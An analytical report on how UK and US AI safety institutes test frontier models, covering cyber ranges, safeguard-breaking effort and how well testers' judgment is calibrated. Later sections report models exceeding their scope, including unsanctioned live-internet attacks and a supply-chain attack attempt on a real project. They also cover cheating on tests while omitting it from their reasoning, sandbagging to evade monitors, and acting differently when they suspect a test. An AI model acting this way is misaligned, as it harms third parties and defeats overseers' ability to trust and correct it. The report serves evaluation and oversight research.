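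None of UK AISI's existing tasks was long enough to show where the new models would begin to fail; the longest takes an expert 12 hours. Without the token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon, so the institute needed the cap to continue the series. In its July comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute used 70 of its 96 cyber tasks so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. Only eight of the 70 were at expert level.

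The February estimate was also internal. For about three months, people outside government who relied on UK AISI's published work had an estimated doubling time of eight months, although the institute already believed the recent rate was much faster. Ministers may have received the newer figure sooner, but the May publication does not give a date.

### "The Last Ones": one test through time

A second series comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure how well a model can carry out an attack. UK AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to represent a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers give the model access to the network at the start and allow it up to 100 million tokens per run.

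UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The institute later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). In July, it worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts.

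| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | no figure in the text | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | no figure in the text | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | no figure in the text | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

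The intervals are exact binomial intervals, which assume independent runs. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the completion rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is higher than the 26% for ten clean runs in the previous section because the earlier calculation put the whole 5% at one end.

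With so few runs, the two versions of Mythos Preview are hard to tell apart by this measure. If both had the same true completion rate, a gap at least as large as that between three and six successes would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). GPT-5.5 might also be better or worse than either version. The increase from no completions by Opus 4.6 to three by the first Mythos Preview could be chance too, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. Only the difference between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview is fairly secure, because chance would produce a gap of that size in about 1% of cases.

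The average number of steps is more informative, because a run that stops at step 25 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. Mythos Preview was also ahead of Opus 4.6 by that measure. But the steps form a chain, so getting past one obstacle can put several more steps within reach, and a gain of six steps does not mean that a model is 37% better at hacking. There is also evidence for the newer checkpoint from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it completed in three of ten attempts and the first version never completed.

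A single success on the range "The Last Ones" is enough to prove that a model can complete the attack, and repeated testing of earlier models on the same range showed that this capability was new. Success there does not show whether the model could do it against a defended company, because the range has no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Money is probably not the main reason for stopping at ten runs. UK AISI put the cost of one run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. With 100 runs, the intervals for observed rates of 30% and 60% would not overlap, at roughly 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%. Newer models may cost more, and a short access window limits the time for long runs. But when an institute has to report whether one version is more dangerous than another, more runs of a test it already has may be more useful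 than a new test.

### What the record on safeguards measures

UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these as universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across a range of harmful requests. Progress is hard to judge from this result alone, because it has stayed the same while the defences have changed.

The effort experts needed to get around a model's defences is more informative. For biological misuse, they took about 10 minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, with another released six months later. However, this comparison covers only two models, and the first had a weakness that was already public. In other comparisons, experts needed 30 minutes with one company's recent model and about ten times as long with another's. They needed five hours to get around one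 model's defences against biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to get around its defences against another kind of request.

Expert hours depend on the expert as well as the model. If the testers became more skilled during the six months between the two models, the defences improved by more than the 40-fold figure suggests, because testers with the earlier level of skill would have needed even longer on the later model. If the testers found the right approach to the first model early by chance, the figure exaggerates the improvement. UK AISI could reduce this problem by having several people attack the same model independently. In February 2026, it announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a poor guide to what a determined attacker needs.

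UK AISI also found that more capable models are not necessarily harder to misuse. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge had almost no relation to its resistance to attack, accounting for about 10% of the variation. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. An official could use this in an emergency, because a new model's safeguards may be weaker than its predecessor's.

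Developers decide how much of this work appears in system cards, the documents in which they report a model's abilities, safety tests and known risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a separate section on UK AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards. Such sections let readers see at least part of what an institute contributed. CAISI's contribution is easier to follow in its own publications, which mostly concern Chinese models.

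### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented the first of these assessments in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It later assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which was in the first assessment. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

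CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out the method in enough detail for others to follow. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulty together, from a table of which models solved which tasks. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In the spring assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

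This method keeps old results useful for longer. A model does not have to take every test, because the tests it shares with other models place it on the same scale. CAISI could therefore still use results from older cyber benchmarks, and it fitted its overall scale to 35 models. However, the method gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in programming may get the same score as one with the opposite profile. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

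The assessments also include regular checks. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out setup errors. It gave models fixed budgets on the main agent tests. For GLM-5.2, it also published the wording of a special mathematics prompt, without which scores were 5% to 10% lower. Another laboratory could repeat much of this work, apart from the private benchmarks.

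Politics affected how the government presented the first assessment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Some later findings were favourable to Chinese models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried made an agent running on GLM-5.2 follow an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. These results suggest that the method could produce findings the secretary might not have wanted. But publication still depended on politics. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited a press report that the White House had reined in CAISI.

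The two institutes' results also provide a check on each other. Both found GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 on self-contained cyber tasks, although on "The Last Ones" UK AISI found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. The agreement is reassuring, but the results are not fully independent. CAISI ran its agent tests with Inspect, and a fault in this shared software could skew both sets of results in the same direction.

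### Better instruments and some signs of judgment

The institutes have mostly gained better measurement, which lets them quickly compare a new model with earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared about a week after the release, before the deadline for the weights. According to The Decoder, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. A new body could hardly have built the cyber range, tested the comparison models and assessed Kimi K3 in that week.

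The institutes show some judgment in how they use these tools. UK AISI kept its old token cap so that results stayed comparable, while warning that the cap hid part of what models could do. It also declined to announce a new trend from only two models. In April it wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models or track trends, but in July its ranges still had no active defenders.

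The published record contains little evidence of foresight. UK AISI warned against reading its curve of task lengths as a prediction, as it had with the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The warning was reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with no dated forecasts to compare with what happened. Anyone who had treated either doubling time as a forecast would have underestimated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute's publications don't show whether its staff expected such a jump.

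In an emergency, stored results would let an institute tell a minister within hours how a model compared with its predecessors on hacking tasks, provided that it had tested the version in question. Even then, the answer could be out of date, because results can change between checkpoints of the same model. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one could not. If agents were already active on outside networks, the minister would also need to know how many there were and whether shutting down one service would stop them, neither of which can be learned from a score on "The Last Ones".

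## Whether testers' judgment improves with practice

In an emergency, a minister might ask whether shutting down one service would stop a group of agents. Testers couldn't answer that from stored scores, so they would have to use their judgment. Psychologists have studied when practice improves this kind of judgment and when it only makes people more confident.

### When experience produces reliable intuition

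In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to reconcile two opposing views of professional intuition. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually considered a single plan, imagined how it would unfold and changed it if they saw a problem. He also cited nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors. As a young army psychologist in Israel, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

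The two men expected to disagree and mostly did not. They accepted a definition by the economist Herbert Simon, for whom intuition is recognition: something in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information contains the answer. Two conditions follow from this definition:

- The environment must have stable regularities, so that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes.
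- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where a good bet sometimes loses. Forecasts of share prices and long-term political events fail the first condition. A fire crew in a burning skyscraper with unexpected structural damage fails the second, because nobody on the crew has seen enough such fires. People hold wrong intuitions as confidently as right ones, so feeling certain does not make up for failing either condition.

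The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves a New York physician of the early 20th century who seemed able to spot typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The physician made his predictions by feeling each patient's tongue, and his unwashed hands spread the disease, so the predictions always came true.

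In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment kind if the setting where people learn matches the one where they apply what they learned, apart from random noise. They give the example of a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. He never finds out how the others would have performed, however many people he hires this way.

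Testers can learn some patterns from experience. For example, agents often fail for trivial reasons such as a misformatted answer, and they usually score higher on cyber tests when given more compute. But a pattern learned on one generation of models may not hold for the next, and testers do not always find out whether their judgments were right.

### What feedback does for forecasters

People whose work quickly shows them whether their judgments were right can become very well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players. Good calibration is also possible when feedback is slower. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* describes a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds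 of events. They were overconfident by only 3%, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%. The organisers could check the outcome of every forecast, which is rarely possible with a warning about a model.

Intelligence analysts are a closer comparison, because they too advise governments based on incomplete evidence. Kelly and Mandel had 70 Canadian analysts take a commercial online course of three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, however, they started out underconfident and became more so. Improvement on one task was not correlated with improvement on the other.

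Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident in general, rather than better at telling when they were right. The study had no comparison group, and it tested analysts on city populations, which are far from their daily work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that testers who become more cautious also get better at judging which of their conclusions are doubtful. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research on over 2,000 intelligence forecasts, which found that analysts were underconfident, especially where they were likely to face the most pressure to account for their judgments. Government testers face similar pressure. The institutes regularly call their findings preliminary or a lower bound. This may well be justified, but too much caution makes a warning less informative.

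The type of feedback also matters. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers, while performance feedback compares how sure they were with how often they were right. The evidence on both is mixed, though performance feedback may work better. Testing supplies a lot of outcome feedback, but it can supply performance feedback only if testers write down how sure they are before they see the result.

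### Which judgments in testing get an answer

The judgments that testers make differ greatly in how soon an answer arrives, and whether one arrives at all.

| Judgment | When the answer comes | What may hide or distort it |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt or larger budget will raise this score | Hours or days | The best prompt may remain undiscovered |
| This score reflects a faulty setup | Hours or days, from the transcripts | Nobody may read the relevant transcript |
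| This patched safeguard will hold | At once if it breaks | A better attack may exist |
| A model that passed the quick tests needs no further testing | Only if someone tests it further | Passing usually ends the testing |
| This model, once released, would help someone cause serious harm | Months or years, or never | Offenders hide their methods, and a fix may prevent the harm |
| Delaying this release was necessary | Never directly | Nobody sees what an earlier release would have done |

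Testers get their best practice from elicitation, where they can make dozens of guesses during one test and see most of them confirmed or refuted within days. For example, a tester who suspects that a model has run out of token budget can raise the limit and see whether performance improves. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on public software engineering tasks, performance rose by about 25%. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) proposes a more rigorous way to do such work, so that evaluators avoid underestimating models.

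If an attack gets through a patched defence, testers know immediately that the patch failed, but if none does, they can't tell whether a different attack would have worked. UK AISI has so far beaten every system's safeguards, so a tester who always predicted success would have been right every time without learning which defences are strong. Predicting how many hours an attack will take would be better practice, because the time varies widely.

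If an institute tests in tiers and gives the slower, more expert tests only to models whose quick results were worrying, its staff cannot learn how often the quick tests miss a danger. The institute could correct this by also giving the full tests to a few randomly chosen models that passed the quick ones. This would use scarce expert time on models that look harmless, when expert attacks are already limited. UK AISI wrote that it usually tried each scenario only once.

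Test ceilings hide another kind of error. Hogarth and colleagues describe managers who notice when an employee falls short but not how much more the employee could have done after finishing the assigned work. Testers are in the same position when a model solves every long task they have. A tester who guessed that the model was slightly better than its predecessor would see the same perfect score as one who guessed that it was far better.

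The most important question for a release decision is whether the model would help someone carry out an attack, and it is also the hardest to answer. Someone who used a model to plan an attack would have reason to conceal it, and investigators might not know whether the attack would have happened without the model. A year without a known attack after a release could mean that the model was harmless, that its safeguards worked, or that nobody capable had tried.

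### Why a successful warning leaves little evidence

Suppose testers warn a developer that its model will give useful help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer fixes the safeguard and releases the model, and no attack follows. The fix may have prevented an attack, or nobody would ever have used the weakness, and the testers can't tell which from the outcome. Unlike the typhoid doctor, whose actions produced the evidence that he was right, testers who get a weakness fixed remove the evidence that would have shown whether the danger was real.

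The developer can still check part of the judgment by repeating the attack on the old version to confirm that the weakness existed. The UK government said in December 2025 that work with companies had helped to fix vulnerabilities before models came into wide use. Each confirmed weakness of this kind is useful feedback on the testers' technical skill. It provides little evidence of whether anyone would have exploited the weakness or whether the harm would have justified a delay, and it would be indefensible to leave some weaknesses open to find out.

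The resulting record is therefore a list of disasters that did not happen. Supporters can read it as successes and critics as false alarms, and the outcomes alone don't show who is right. Testers might also draw the wrong lesson from a bad experience. In what researchers call the "hot stove" effect, people avoid something that once went badly and so never discover that it usually goes well. An institute that lost a company's goodwill over one mistaken warning might stop giving warnings on similar evidence, and so never learn how many would have been right.

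### Whether the institutes score their own predictions

The simplest remedy is a dated log in which each tester records the probability of a specific result before a test, and someone scores the prediction afterwards. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A tester who gave an 80% chance that experts would defeat a safeguard within a day scores 0.04 if the experts succeed and 0.64 if they fail. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Over many predictions, the log would show whether experienced testers do better than new ones.

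Neither institute appears to have published such a log. UK AISI's preregistration comes close, since it includes the headline claims that staff expect. But its stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, reduce work and uncertainty during the test, and leave time for quality checks. UK AISI does not mention later comparing the expected claims with the results, and no entry in its website's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, describes such a comparison. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, but this did not require anyone to predict a score.

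UK AISI does not offer its published doubling times for cyber tasks as forecasts, so they are not a substitute for scored forecasts. Either institute may score forecasts internally. If so, publishing even the totals would be useful, and old totals would reveal little about any company's model.

UK AISI has measured how long experts take on some of its cyber tasks and only estimated the times for the rest. It could easily check its estimators' judgment by having them estimate times for some of the measured tasks, without seeing the measurements, and comparing the two. It would then know how far to trust the remaining estimates, on which its time horizons partly depend.

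### How many judgments it takes to recognise a good team

A worked example with invented rates shows how long a record must be. Suppose that a good team is right 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%, and that an observer begins with even odds on which team she is watching. Each correct judgment multiplies the odds in favour of the good team by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so if the team really is the good one, the average gain per judgment is

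0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.226.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.226 gives about 13 judgments with known outcomes.

Thirteen judgments is only an average. If the team gets 12 of the 13 right, the odds are about 32 to 1, but with 11 right they are only about 5 to 1. A team with a true rate of 90% would get at least 12 right about 62% of the time. Smaller differences take many more judgments to detect, about 82 to tell a 90% team from an 80% team at the same odds, and one would arguably hope for a gain of that size from a few years of practice.

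For judgments about elicitation, an institute could collect 13 answers within a single test. They would be worth somewhat less than the 13 independent answers the calculation assumes, because a tester who misreads one model may make the same mistake on many tasks.

Consequential judgments, such as whether a release would add a serious risk, accumulate far more slowly. UK AISI tested over 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. If testers made one such judgment per model and every judgment got a clear answer, the institute would have the 13 it needs in less than a year. But most of these judgments get a late answer or none. If one in five were resolved (another invented rate), reaching 13 would take more than four years at three a year, which is longer than either institute has existed. Detecting the smaller improvement, from 80% to 90%, would take about 27 years.

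Even a long record can mislead if serious danger is rare. If nine models in ten are harmless, a team that approves every model is right 90% of the time but misses every dangerous one. An observer would have to count missed dangers and false alarms separately, and there would be few missed dangers to count. Kahneman and Klein note a similar problem with loan officers. Few borrowers default, which makes defaults hard to predict, and statistical formulas have largely replaced the officers' judgment. Such formulas require many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and testers of frontier models have neither.

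### Skill at recognising poor evidence

The calculation may apply the wrong standard to the institutes. In the first hours of a crisis, an adviser may be most useful for noticing bad evidence, such as a score from an older version of the model or three officials repeating one company's account. Kahneman and Klein point out that people tend to be too confident when evidence is both flimsy and redundant. An adviser who habitually asks where results came from can stop a minister from acting on such evidence, even if the adviser has no record of accurate forecasts.

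Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise a situation as abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and cite physicians who notice that a case fits no familiar diagnosis. Testers practise this skill daily and get fairly good feedback. When a model solves a task suspiciously fast, they can open the transcript and see whether it did the work or found a way to cheat. Transect, a tool UK AISI released in 2026, helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. UK AISI has also developed a statistical method for assessing how reliable automated graders are.

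This is the best argument that testing experience would help in an emergency. It assumes that the crisis will produce evidence of a kind testers know, but not that testers are skilled at forecasting. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated", meaning that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse with signs of fraud, and neither they nor the people around them can easily tell where the skill ends. A tester who can spot a faulty transcript may be no better than anyone else at judging whether an executive is leaving something out. She may also have to give advice before the company has handed over any transcripts.

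Knowing that evidence is weak does not settle what to do, either. A minister who learns that a report of escaped agents rests on one unreliable log still has to decide whether to risk an unnecessary shutdown or a dangerous delay. Working out what happened can also take far longer than noticing that something is wrong. On 23 October 2026, UK AISI published its examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that its targets rely on), about three months after the tests in which it did so.

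Training can reduce the gap. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who experienced a simulated random process many times gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. UK AISI already has material suited to such training. It has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, a controlled exercise in which investigators look for something the organisers have hidden. In September 2026 it also reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

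The institute could show testers such cases with the ending removed, give them an hour, and ask for a probability and a recommendation. Each session would produce a scored judgment, so collecting 13 would take weeks instead of years. But the testers would be practising on failures that somebody had already found or invented, so a good score would not show how they would handle one nobody had thought of.

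## Whether lessons from earlier models apply to newer ones

Training testers on old models' failures helps only if new models fail in similar ways. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a tester with two years' experience has worked with several generations. Some of what she learned from the earliest models may be wrong for the latest.

Baselines from earlier models are a good guide while models change gradually. They can mislead when a model does something new, because having no recorded cases of a behaviour in earlier models looks like evidence of safety even if nobody was looking for it.

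Testers can also misjudge the pace of gradual change. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a hardened company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

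This is one of the institute's few predictions that outsiders can check. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, and a configuration error had given the models more access than the institute intended. Still, an official who relied on the prediction would have expected more time to prepare. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, besides scoring higher, the two newer models designed experiments and built their own tools in a way the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

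### The runs of July 2026

The clearest case of a new kind of behaviour came from a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

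UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of its sandboxes, as Scientific American pointed out. The institute said it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, but "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but included no explanation of how they were allowed to use the open internet.

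Both assumptions came from experience with weaker models. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and an earlier cyber test had given it a warning. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published four days before the runs began, describes that test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The institute then strengthened its systems, which protected the institute but not the other people the agents targeted in July.

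Configuration errors also explain part of what happened in July. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task within them.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access, and it ran Zero Energy that way. This prevents a repeat of July but makes the tests less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. Offline tests also can't show whether an agent would leave outsiders alone if it could reach them. The configuration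 error in Zero Energy suggests that the new checks do not yet catch everything.

### What the pooled rate hides

The earlier figure of a 43% chance that a ten-run test would have shown nothing in July comes from pooling all the models. It changes a great deal when each model is taken separately.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance that ten runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
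| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | – |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 43% |

Ten test runs would probably have exposed the problem in Mythos 5 but missed it in GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding no cases in the other five models is weak evidence that they lack the problem, because they averaged only about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

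The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but these were not. One agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. When one bad run makes others more likely, bad runs tend to cluster, and a short test at another time is more likely to miss them all. The runs also differed in setup, since they used two ranges and only some had the faulty prompt.

A rate therefore describes how a model behaves in a particular test. Anthropic later replayed the most serious July run from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% is much higher than the 21% in the table partly because each replay started after the agent had tried other ways to solve the task and failed.

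### Testing the next model for the same behaviour

When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, it used what it had already learned. It ran the model in a full simulation, where no live system was at risk, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

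A ten-run test would have missed this behaviour about 3% of the time in Astra and about 52% of the time in GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI looked for it in the newer model because of what had happened in July, but a team that had relied on ten clean runs of the older model would have had no particular reason to do so.

After the July runs, UK AISI clarified the prompt to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside them. Unlike the older models, Astra also often asked for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A tester used to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never asked, might have taken these requests as a sign of caution.

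OpenAI's own tests gave a different ranking. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Both results can be correct, because ordinary programming work probably offers fewer reasons to break the rules than a hard cyber task. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them. An official who read only the announcement would have thought the new model was simply better behaved.

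### Cheating on tests

Three further behaviours make it harder to draw conclusions from a test in which nothing appears to go wrong. The best measured is cheating. UK AISI defines it as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. CAISI defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. CAISI's definition applies whether or not the model knew it was doing anything wrong, because the score is invalid either way.

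UK AISI had an automated monitor search the transcripts of its cyber tests for attempts to cheat, and found some by every model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

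These are minimum rates, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating that had succeeded, which was much rarer. On its internal benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, in at least 4.8% of logs the model had cheated by crashing the target instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and the automatic grader had accepted this. On a public set of hacking challenges, 0.3% of logs contained a solution that the model had looked up online.

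Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which can distort comparisons between generations. If older models cheated successfully and staff fixed the loophole before testing a newer model, the older models' scores are too high and progress looks slower than it was. CAISI adds that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. UK AISI says that staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating affected them.

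That review takes time, and the institute found no easy substitute for it. When staff asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The models also often did not mention it in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Testers therefore cannot assume a run is clean just because the model reports nothing unusual and its written reasoning looks innocent.

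Earlier cheating rates may not help predict the next model's behaviour. UK AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and attributed the differences mainly to how developers train their models. But CAISI cites a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two studies measured different things, but a tester choosing which model to watch would have had little other evidence. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in UK AISI's results, and a tester who expected the same of Mythos 5 would have been unprepared for that model's behaviour in July.

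### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to detect than other causes of a low score because improving the test setup may not raise the score.

When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These results come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that it underperforms on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

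UK AISI relied on that kind of evidence when it searched its old transcripts for sandbagging. The same search of Astra's transcripts would be less reassuring, because Astra has shown that it can deliberately underperform without being detected by a monitor that reads its reasoning. A low score on a dangerous task is then weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testers would need another check, such as training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps.

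### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results are weaker evidence, especially when the model behaves well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model behaves dangerously in 20% of the runs it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, there is an 11% chance that ten runs will show no dangerous behaviour. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, it behaves dangerously in only 4% of all runs, and that chance rises to 66%. A hundred runs would still almost certainly expose the problem, but no number of runs would expose it if the model recognised every test.

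The institutes' published figures don't show how often current models recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results for Astra, which may have acted differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated. It could have misbehaved more because its actions seemed harmless, or less because it seemed to be under observation.

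In the institute's follow-up to the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the first possibility by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary given to the model to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

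A model's statement that it thought it was in a simulation therefore does little to excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This doesn't apply to good behaviour, because a model that behaves well while suspecting a test may behave differently elsewhere.

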